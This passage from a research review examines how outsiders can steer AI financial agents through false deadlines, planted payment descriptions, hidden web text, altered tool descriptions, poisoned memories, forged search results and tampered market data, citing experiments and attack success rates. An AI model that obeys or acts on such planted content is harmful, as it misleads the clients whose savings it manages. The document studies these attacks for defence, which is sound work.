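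The small model studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of these cases because it almost always chose whichever option came first. The size of the reward made practically no difference. The original Qwen3-4B depended less on the order of the options, though swapping them still often changed its answer. It was right in only 24% of cases, and when the deadline was two years away, it chose the ten-year payment 82% of the time.

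Frontier models did far better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the option that would pay out in time in 95% to 100% of cases. The Claude models seem to have used a shortcut, choosing the six-month payment whenever the deadline was less than ten years away. This worked because the later option always took ten years. The shortcut would presumably fail a client who had a four-year deadline and a later option that paid out in three years.

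The frontier models' accuracy also means changing the deadline changes the decision. Claude Opus 4.7 never chose the ten-year payment when the deadline was five years away and always chose it when the deadline was ten years away. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing it rose from 3% to 100%. If these models believed a false deadline, they would reverse a correct choice almost every time.

Without a stated deadline, some models also became sensitive to the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were mostly unaffected by order. Whoever writes a comparison page decides the order of its options, so even a page with no false statements might sway an agent that doesn't know its client's deadline.

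The promised sum mattered too. Without a deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year option 62.5% of the time when it paid $100,000 and every time when it paid $300,000 or more. It should respond to a better offer, but it would probably respond to an exaggerated one in the same way. (Even the $100,000 works out at about 18% a year, which is more than most honest investments can promise.)

### Following the client's preferences, or someone else's

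In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to change models' time preferences with a one-line instruction. They tested 12 models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba, telling each to be "future-oriented" in some trials and "present-oriented" in others. The models chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which the researchers lowered from 20 cents to 13. They converted the point at which a model began choosing the later payment into a discount factor, the fraction of its value that the later payment keeps.

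The largest possible gap between the two conditions was 0.33, between discount factors of 0.95 and 0.62. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to it. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the prompt. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini favoured the sooner payment when asked to imagine living through a national disaster, and the later one when cast as a finance minister.

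The test is coarse. A model that waits three extra weeks for 20 cents rather than take 19 could have any yearly discount rate from zero to about 140%, so the answer can't separate a careful saver from a reckless one. The stakes were also trivial, and all 12 models are now old. Still, the result shows that a vague description of someone's attitude to time had little effect on most models of that generation.

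Giving models a precise interest rate had a much larger effect. Fish and colleagues repeated their test with a line stating the user's yearly interest rate, which they varied from 1% to 20%. They offered later sums just above and just below the break-even point, where mistakes are easiest to make. The 15 models tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. The version of GPT-4o that had misread "future-oriented" in the other study scored 98%. Changing an irrelevant detail, the user's name, had no significant effect on six models' choices across 36 names, and the choice of model explained 98% of the variation.

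A client needs this kind of obedience. If her debts cost 12% a year, her agent should use 12%, whatever rate the model would otherwise apply. But the model does this by applying a number from its context, and it could apply an outsider's number just as accurately. A model that ignored stated time preferences would be safe from false ones, but it would also ignore the client's own, which would make it useless to her. The unresponsive models in Mazyaki and colleagues' study were hard to steer only in this sense.

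The conflict can be avoided, because applying a rate and judging who supplied it are different skills. A model could use the rate in the client's profile and disregard claims about her preferences on web pages. This is harder when the client never states a rate, as most people don't. Her agent then has to work one out from savings rates, inflation and the cost of her debts, which it's supposed to look up. An outsider who falsified those figures would change the rate through information the agent is right to use.

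A model's time preferences can also be changed without any text. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) altered the internal activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They first found the activation pattern that separated short-term answers, such as a plan for the next 30 days, from long-term ones, such as a position to reach in ten years. Adding or subtracting this pattern changed the model's choices about money, even though no such choices had been used to find it. For a ten-year delay, the model required a later sum more than 56 times as large when steered toward impatience as when steered toward patience. As with the similar experiments on risk, this method requires control of the computer running the model. It is not known whether a web page full of short-term language would have a weaker effect of the same kind.

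### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which a third party's planted content changed an agent's discount rate, its client's deadline or a savings plan. In the prompt studies above, the researchers wrote the lines about time and gave them to the model directly. That outsiders could influence these decisions is therefore an inference. Models act on the rates and deadlines they receive, and in Wang and Saxena's trading experiment they often acted on fabricated news, so they would probably act on fabricated facts about time. The inference is stronger for false claims about offers and markets than for false claims about the client, which her profile would contradict.

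Researchers have tested false urgency on web agents, though in shopping and booking rather than saving. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they didn't intend. One group of 80 tasks used countdown timers, limited-time offers and claims of scarcity. The agent could always avoid the dark pattern and still finish its task. The researchers ran each task ten times.

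| Who used the site | Share of attempts in which false urgency worked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 50.0% |
| People | 22.7% |

No agent ended up with the unwanted result on versions of the sites without dark patterns. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 ran in different agent software from the other four, so their lower rates may not be due to the models. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

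A false countdown is a form of information injection, because it gives the agent no instructions. An agent can't ignore all countdowns, because some deadlines are real. Cuvin and colleagues grouped timers with scarcity claims, so their figures don't show the separate effect of each. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) separates them, with a timer in one product description and a low-stock notice in another. Time pressure may also work without an exact deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar found that repeated reminders to hurry produced more deals than a countdown in seconds in simulated job negotiations between GPT-5.1 agents, though the reminders came from the researchers.

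These experiments measure whether an agent acts in haste, which is only one way of getting a decision about time wrong. They can't show whether a fake closing date on a five-year savings bond would persuade an agent to lock up a client's house deposit. The agent would have more reason to hesitate over the bond than over a bunch of flowers, provided the client's own deadline was in its context.

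## How outsiders' text reaches the agent and stays there

A false interest rate or deadline can change a savings plan only if it gets into the agent's context. Outsiders have five main ways to put it there.

| Route | Who can write to it | What the agent takes it for | How long it lasts | Whether the client could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment descriptions | Anyone who can send the client money | Part of the bank's records | As long as the agent can read the transaction | Yes, in her statement |
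| Web pages and search results | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | Evidence for the task | Until the page changes or drops out of the search results | Not always, because pages can contain hidden text |
| Tools and data feeds | The tool's maker, and anyone whose posts or prices it collects | Directions for using the tool, or market data | As long as the tool stays connected | Rarely |
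| Documents and messages | Anyone who can send her a file or an email | Material she wants it to read, or her own words if she pastes it | One conversation, or as long as the agent can search the file | Usually, apart from hidden text |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent saves | Her preferences, or facts it already knows | Until someone deletes it | In many products, if she opens the settings |

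### Payment descriptions

Anyone who knows a client's account number can send her a tiny payment, such as two cents, with a note attached. The note becomes part of her transaction history, so an agent may trust it as much as the bank's own data. The client can read the note too, but few people look closely at such small payments.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker only had to send the account holder €0.02 with instructions planted in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the bank's AI assistant retrieved the description with the rest of the record and followed the instructions. It displayed a fake request from the bank to log in again. The request appeared inside the bank's own app and could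 mention real transactions, which would make it more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

The assistant already had filters against prompt injection. Such filters easily catch crude attempts, but this text resembled ordinary transaction data and looked harmless on its own. The researchers later confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the problem. This account comes from their company, Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports reaching another bank's assistant through payment references and an uploaded PDF. The bank fixed that flaw in July 2026.

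The bunq test ended in attempted theft, but a payment note could also contain a false claim about a fund or the client's plans. A filter that looks for instructions would have even less to detect in such a note.

### Web pages and search results

Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let strangers add comments or reviews. An agent comparing savings accounts treats what it finds as evidence, and several pages repeating one false claim can look like independent agreement. The client could visit the same pages and still miss the planted text, because formatting can hide words from people while leaving them readable to software.

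*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns on the live web that used hidden text. In one, a site posed as documentation for a programming library and told agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

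The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency portfolios, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official address. This is closer to steering, because the text was meant to change which source an agent would trust and did not ask for a payment. When models could compare the fake site with the real one, none accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when reading it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A trusted reference therefore helps, but an agent comparing unfamiliar funds may not have one.

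### Tools, documents and messages

Every tool comes with a description of what it does and when to use it. The tool's maker writes this text, and the agent treats it much like an instruction manual. The maker can change it after the client has approved the tool.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration of this by security researchers at Invariant Labs. They built a tool that supplied a random fact each day and connected it to an assistant that could also use WhatsApp. The tool later changed its own description, and the new text led the assistant to send the user's message history to a stranger through the WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved that tool, so the approval step gave no protection. The demonstration used MCP, the standard through which Robinhood and Interactive Brokers connect outside agents. A client who links her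 agent to her broker and later adds an unrelated tool could face a similar risk.

Data feeds such as Robinhood's tracker of social-media narratives can carry text written by strangers, even if the feeds' operators are honest. False news can reach a trading agent in the same way.

Anyone who can send the client a file or an email can put text in front of the agent. A company's purchasing agent, for example, reads offers from every supplier. The agent usually reads a document because the client asked it to, which lends the contents some of the client's authority. The agent could also have trouble telling a passage about "investors like you" in a fund brochure from information about the client.

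### Memory

An attacker who can't write to the agent's database directly has to get text into its memory through one of the other routes. Many assistants save short statements from a conversation, such as the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions. When the assistant uses these statements in a later conversation, there may be nothing to show that one of them came from a stranger's website.

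Companies are already using prompts to try to plant promotional entries in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many of the links were behind website buttons that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog tried to become the assistant's preferred source on cryptocurrency and finance. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store.

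The request arrived as the visitor's own message, so an assistant that obeyed only its user could still have followed it. All 31 companies were real businesses, and free tools made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the comments strangers post there.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure doesn't show how many people clicked, how many entries assistants stored or how many recommendations changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its example of a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency is hypothetical.

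Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested what happens once a false entry is in an agent's memory. They studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, whose bots managed over $25 million. ElizaOS kept one history for all of an agent's users and platforms. The researchers sent an agent a Discord message that contained a fabricated conversation followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked it on X to transfer some cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the attacker's address. This transfer took place on a test network, but in an earlier trial without false memories, a request in a reply on X had made the agent send a small amount of real cryptocurrency.

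To measure the effect more broadly, the researchers built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and over 500 attacks. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its multi-step tasks. Some of the attacks resembled steering. In one trading example, the false memory replaced the token the user wanted with another, with the user's own security policy as the stated reason.

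Stronger models were much better at resisting instructions injected into tool results. These injections almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the researchers gave them an advantage by including the user's name and the model's name. False memories, however, still worked 55.1% of the time on the strongest model. Warnings in the agent's standing instructions also helped much less against false memories than against injected instructions, and subtler false memories often worked even when the standing instructions required the agent to ask for confirmation.

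The 55.1% applies to entries already in memory, because the researchers put them there themselves. An outsider's overall chance would be lower, since an agent might never save the text. The models tested are also old, and there are no comparable results for the models brokers offer now. Training seems able to help. After the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on examples of false memories, the attack success rate on single-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%.

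### A false preference over four years

The agent's memory matters more for a plan than for a single purchase. A false news story affects only the reviews in which the agent reads it, but a false memory can affect all 48 monthly reviews before the client buys her house.

Memory can also give a stranger's claim the client's authority. An agent has good reason to ignore a web page that contradicts the client's profile, but if the same claim is in memory, it can look like something she said last spring. Microsoft says poisoned assistants treat planted entries as legitimate user preferences. The agent may prefer the entry to the original profile because the entry is newer and people change their minds.

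Suppose a false entry raises her stock share by 24 percentage points, the smallest average change Bakshi and colleagues found when a client's answer about risk changed. This puts an extra $9,600 of her initial $40,000 into stocks. If the agent applies the same share to her monthly contributions, the extra amount reaches about $16,500 after four years, ignoring returns. A 30% fall just before she buys would cost her almost $5,000 more than if the agent had followed her own preferences, and she couldn't wait for the market to recover.

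A false deadline could do similar harm. If the agent plans for her purchase two years too late, it may choose a bond that barely changes her monthly statement but matures after she needs the money.

The error may also spread if the agent summarises each review and copies the false preference into its own notes. Deleting the original entry would leave those copies in place. Patlan and colleagues warn that planted text can enter memory through the agent's summaries, though they tested transfers and trades and did not follow a savings plan over repeated reviews.

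### Text that waits

Some planted text has no effect until a condition is met. The ElizaOS agent with the false memory behaved normally until someone asked for a transfer. Invariant Labs' tool was harmless at first and changed later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) reports a similar delay in a threat model from the security company Forcepoint. In that model, an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

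An attacker doesn't always need to write the condition into the text. Many agents store more than they can usefully put in the context, so their software retrieves only the entries that seem relevant to the current task. It would leave a false statement about house purchases out of a conversation about groceries but retrieve it when the agent reviewed the deposit. Attackers can also exploit retrieval deliberately. AgentPoison, which Patlan and colleagues cite, optimises trigger phrases to make the agent more likely to retrieve a planted entry.

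Such delays make testing less informative. A client who tests her agent for a week might find nothing wrong, because she never asked the question that would bring up the false entry. If its advice changes months later, she is unlikely to connect the change with a button she clicked on a website. Even a provider with complete records would have to look far back to find the cause.

### Attempts and losses

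Attempts to plant instructions seem to be increasing. SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point, whose detections of prompt injection in outside content rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of these detections may be false positives, and they don't show whether an agent followed the planted instructions. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools aimed at agents.

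There is much less evidence of losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but Zscaler's findings don't establish this. The cryptocurrency address on the payment site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the address in earlier schemes. The four models that paid did so in Zscaler's test, where no real money was at risk.

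Small thefts could also go unreported. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the sums low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Losses from steering would be even harder to detect because they look like ordinary bad investments. The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that steering is rare.

### What benchmarks count as success

Researchers often measure instruction injection with *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools to handle email, bookings, workplace chat and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. The banking part has 11 tools, and its 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals can be paired in 144 ways.

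Each test gives the agent a user's task and places an injection where outside text would naturally appear, such as in a file. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated accounts. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it checks whether a specific event happened, such as a transfer, so no language model has to judge the result. This makes the scores easy to reproduce.

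It also means the usual score would miss most steering. Suppose the attacker's goal is a payment to a certain account, and the planted text instead leads the agent to pick a more expensive fund. The program finds no such payment and records a failed attack. AgentDojo separately checks whether the agent still completed the user's task, which would catch an unpaid bill. But a request to invest savings sensibly has many acceptable results, and a program can't easily tell a reasonable fund from one the agent chose because of a planted sentence.

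Most banking tasks also leave the agent little room to choose. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that reuses them, sorts the 16 tasks by how much the user has left open. Only one leaves the action itself open, eleven leave some of its details open, and four specify everything. By comparison, the client saving for a house has specified little beyond the amount and the date.

To count biased choices, a benchmark's designers could name the biased choice in advance, as Patlan and colleagues did with the replaced token, or compare the agent's choices with and without the planted text, as Wang and Saxena did.

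### The rates that developers publish

Developers now report attack success rates for some new models, often in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. Anthropic's published figures are the most detailed. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, a security company, ran some of the tests.

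| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
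| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

An attacker who can make many attempts is much more likely to succeed. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and over 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that the model consistently withstood some attacks and was weak against others. An outsider can search for the attacks that work by publishing many pages, sending many small payments, or first testing the text privately on the same model.

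An attack's success also depends on where the text appears. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards, but did badly when operating a graphical interface. A single attack success rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform inside a particular broker's app.

Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though this result applies to Anthropic's own software. In the general test, attacks succeeded almost three times as often against Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model in Robinhood's demonstration, as against Opus 5. Anthropic has since released newer models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review from November, that the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 again covers prompt injection in agents.

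OpenAI's models have improved as well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injections well but did worse against those that arrived through tools and outside content, the routes open to strangers. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison does not cover GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, the OpenAI models in Robinhood's demonstration. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

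Agents running on the same model are likely to respond to the same page in similar ways. With a 2% success rate, a given planted page might therefore fail with almost all of them or work with most, rather than mislead 2% of those that read it. These rates also cover only planted instructions, so a model with a perfect score could still recommend a fund because a page understated its fees.

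## Tampered data in savings and investment advice

Two experiments from 2026 measured how false information changes the financial advice that agents give. Both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, researchers altered the output of the agent's own data tools, and 93% of its replies recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the client. In the other, researchers added forged web pages to the agent's search results, and it never recommended the product those pages promoted.

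### Altered market data

*Sell Me This Stock*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, replayed 23-turn advisory conversations on eight models. Each conversation ran twice, once with true data from the agent's tools and once with tampered data. The paper's March version, *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models and described the design in detail.

The ten clients had a low or moderate risk tolerance, and their messages came from a public dataset of advisory conversations. At each turn, the agent called tools for market data and news, then recommended a ranked shortlist of stocks from ten well-known companies. The researchers gave each company a risk score from 1 to 5. Verizon and Procter & Gamble scored 1, Amazon 4 and Tesla 5. The agent should recommend no stock above 2 to clients with a low risk tolerance and none above 3 to those with a moderate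 tolerance.

In the tampered runs, the market-data tool reversed the risk scores, so Tesla appeared among the safest stocks and Verizon among the riskiest. It also altered volatility, past losses and expected returns to match, and listed a fund that triples the daily moves of the Nasdaq index as very safe. The news tool added false headlines consistent with the altered data. The client profile stayed correct, as it does when the stock-share formula is given a false volatility.

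Wu and colleagues call this a stress test, not a realistic attack. To do the same, an outsider would have to compromise a data provider or run one of the data apps connected to the agent. But when the researchers tried milder tampering, moving each risk score by at most one point and leaving the headlines unchanged, Sonnet 4.6 still recommended an unsuitable stock in 93.9% of turns.

One client had debts, a short time horizon and a low risk tolerance, and wanted steady income. With true data, Sonnet 4.6 kept only the stocks that scored 2 or less and recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. With tampered data, it applied the same rule and recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, which all had a true score of 4. GPT-5.2 was less affected at this point and still chose Linde, Procter & Gamble and ExxonMobil. Qwen3-32B, an open model, chose Tesla, Amazon and the leveraged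 fund.

Across the eight models, 65% to 99% of turns with tampered data included an unsuitable stock. These figures overstate the effect of the tampering, because the seven models in the March version also recommended stocks too risky for the client in 46% to 78% of turns with true data. For Sonnet 4.6, the tampering raised the rate from 78% to 93%. A turn counted if it included even one unsuitable stock, and only four of the ten stocks suited a client with a low risk tolerance. Some clients also asked for riskier stocks later in the conversation, but the researchers still judged the advice by the risk tolerance those clients had first stated.

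The first turn gives a cleaner comparison, because the clients had not yet commented on any stocks. Nine of Sonnet 4.6's ten shortlists stayed within the client's limit when the data was true, but none did when it was tampered with. All ten of the shortlists based on tampered data included Amazon.

The menu contained only stocks and one leveraged fund, so even the shortlists counted as suitable would have been wrong for the client saving for a house deposit. The experiment measures whether an agent picks the safer stocks. It does not test whether false data would make the agent move money out of a savings account.

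### Why the usual quality score misses the damage

Developers often judge recommendations by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score that originated in search engines. Every item has a relevance grade, and an item counts for less the further down the list it appears. For a list of three items with grades g₁, g₂ and g₃, the discounted gain is:

DCG = g₁ / log₂(2) + g₂ / log₂(3) + g₃ / log₂(4)

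Dividing this by the gain of the best possible list gives the NDCG, so a perfect list scores 1.

Suppose an agent recommends three of six available funds to a cautious client. The funds and grades are invented, and risk runs from 1 to 5, as in the experiment.

| Place | True data | Grade | Risk | Tampered data | Grade | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government bond fund | 3 | 1 | Technology fund | 3 | 5 |
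| 2 | Utilities fund | 2 | 2 | Property fund | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Money-market fund | 1 | 1 | Mining fund | 1 | 5 |

Both lists have a gain of 3 + 1.26 + 0.5, or 4.76. The best possible list would have grades of 3, 3 and 2, and a gain of 5.89. Both lists therefore have an NDCG of 0.81, although every fund in the second is too risky for the client. The formula does not include risk, and the grades are the same for every client, so a technology fund that deserves a 3 as an investment also counts as a 3 for a client saving for a house deposit, for whom it is far too risky.

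The same thing happened in the experiment, where the grades came from an expert ranking of the stocks. Wu and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score, which sets a stock's grade to zero if the stock exceeds the client's risk limit. In the invented example, the tampered list would have an adjusted score of zero.

| Model | Turns with an unsuitable stock (tampered data) | NDCG, true data | NDCG, tampered data | Adjusted score, true data | Adjusted score, tampered data |
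|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.6% | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.467 | 0.290 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.0% | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.508 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.443 | 0.333 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.4% | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.384 | 0.305 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 67.8% | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.278 | 0.272 |

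Four of the seven models had a higher NDCG with tampered data than with true data. A provider that tracked only this score would have had no reason to investigate.

The risky stocks in this set happened to have good grades, which might have hidden the damage. The researchers therefore reassigned the risk scores so that the stocks with the worst grades were the riskiest, and repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6. The NDCG with tampered data was still about 95% of its value with true data. Blending usefulness and safety into the grades according to each client's risk tolerance didn't expose the problem either. A stock that was too risky for a client could still earn a good grade through its other strengths, whereas suitability requires a risk limit that other strengths can't offset.

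### How the agents handled the false figures

*Sell Me This Stock* reports that when agents cited a risk score, they repeated the false one 80% of the time over 1,840 turns. In the March version, the share was 100% for both Qwen models, 85% for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6, and 11% for Ministral 3 14B, whose advice was erratic in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 described high-risk stocks as safe, stable or suitable for cautious investors in 69% of the turns where they came up, more than any other model.

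No agent rejected the data in any turn. Sonnet 4.6 came closest by noticing a problem in about 2% of turns, but its recommendations did not change. Tesla's false score of 1 conflicted with the model's knowledge of the company, and in 79% of the turns where it cited that score, it reconciled the two by wrongly describing 1 as the highest risk. It did not do this with Amazon, whose false score was less implausible.

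Wu and colleagues falsified the current data and the agent's memory separately to find out which caused the damage. In one test, they supplied false data at every turn but replaced the agent's memory each time with the version from the untampered conversation. They also falsified each kind of data alone. They ran these tests only on Sonnet 4.6.

| False material | Turns with an unsuitable stock |
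|---|---|
| None | 78.3% |
| Headlines only | 78.7% |
| Memory only | 83.0% |
| Volatility, losses and returns only | 83.9% |
| Risk scores only | 84.3% |
| All the tool data, with true memory | 94.8% |
| All the tool data and memory | 92.6% |

False data in the current turn was therefore enough to produce about 95% of the violations, and cleaning the memory made no real difference. This is consistent with the strong effect of false memories in Patlan and colleagues' cryptocurrency tests, because the memory here couldn't store a persuasive false story. It could hold only a risk level, a few goals and constraints from fixed lists, and recent choices.

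The headlines had almost no effect on their own. Wu and colleagues report that the headlines significantly changed the rankings, by an average of 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Sonnet 4.6's rankings changed by 0.174 when the researchers repeated the conversations with true data. The share of unsuitable advice also barely changed. The agent seems to have relied on the true risk scores while they were still available and disregarded the headlines.

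### Remedies that failed

The researchers first tried asking the agent to check its own advice, but this failed because the agent used the same tampered data for the check. If the tool gives Amazon a risk score of 2 and the client's limit is 2, the recommendation passes however carefully the agent compares the two numbers.

A better check would compare the tool's figures with the model's existing information about the companies. On one frontier model, this check flagged the tampering in 99% to 100% of turns, yet the advice was no more suitable overall. Detecting false data evidently does not ensure that an agent stops using it. The agent in this experiment also had no other source of figures and could recommend only stocks from the tool's list, so it could do little in response to a warning. An agent that could decline to recommend anything might have done better.

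The researchers also examined activations inside Gemma 3 12B with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into distinct features. Some features responded differently to reversed risk scores than to randomly shuffled ones, so the manipulation was detectable in the model's activity. But directly changing the activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. The paper concludes that safe use requires a suitability check against data the agent can't influence.

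### Forged web pages

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the false information comes from the open web. Its framework, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with normal search results and six times with forged ones, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the promoted product or service, even with a caveat such as advice to consult a professional.

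There were five kinds of forgery. The first used hidden text on a page to give either instructions or false facts. The second paired a misleading summary in the search results with a harmless page. The third imitated an authoritative source. The fourth used three sources that agreed and seemed independent, and the fifth used three that agreed and cited each other.

| Kind of forgery | Attack success rate, all subjects | Attack success rate, finance |
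|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Misleading search summary | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| One fake authority | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Three sources that seem independent | 24.8% | 10.5% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 18.2% |

Forged pages that seemed to agree with each other worked far better than anything hidden. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, adding sources that seemed independent raised the attack's success rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or changing where the forged pages appeared in the results made almost no difference. Counting sources is a reasonable way to judge a claim when the sources are independent, but a single promoter can publish all three.

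The model affected the success rate at least as much as the kind of forgery did. Overall success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, was at 12.5%, so a client who chose a cheaper plan could get weaker protection without knowing it.

The test software put the forged pages directly into the search results. An outsider who first had to get them ranked there would succeed less often than in these tests. The products were also fictional, and a promoter who made false claims about a real fund might succeed more often, because the model could confirm that the fund exists.

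### The finance answers

Finance had the lowest attack success rate of the four subjects. The 11 finance questions covered exchange-traded funds, investment strategies and financial products. After reading forged pages, the models recommended the promoted investment in 45 of 858 answers, or about 5%. Three Gemini models gave 31 of those answers. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus gave none.

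A further 75 finance answers moved towards the promoted investment without recommending it, more than in any other subject. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 0 (it matches a correct reference answer) to 1 (the promoted product has replaced the correct answer). An answer rated 0.5 presents the promoted product as a serious option alongside the standard advice. They counted a shift if the rating was at least 0.3 higher than for the tested model's answer with normal search results.

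Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the promoted investment in only one of 66 finance answers, but another 14 shifted towards it. The main success rate doesn't count these shifts, although a client who reads such an answer may still choose the product.

Some of the 75 shifts are probably due to chance. Across all subjects, about 2.5% of failed attacks with hidden instructions showed shifts of this size, though hidden instructions almost never worked and on average moved the answers slightly the other way. In finance, about 9% of the answers without a recommendation shifted this much, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the shifts. Sonnet 4.6 had no such shifts in finance, and on average its answers became more conservative when it read the forged pages.

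### Warning the model about its sources

Chen and colleagues tried a defence prompt, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP, on three of the more vulnerable models. They instructed the models to rank sources by reliability, treat web content as potentially hostile, and look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim.

| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw software |
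|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
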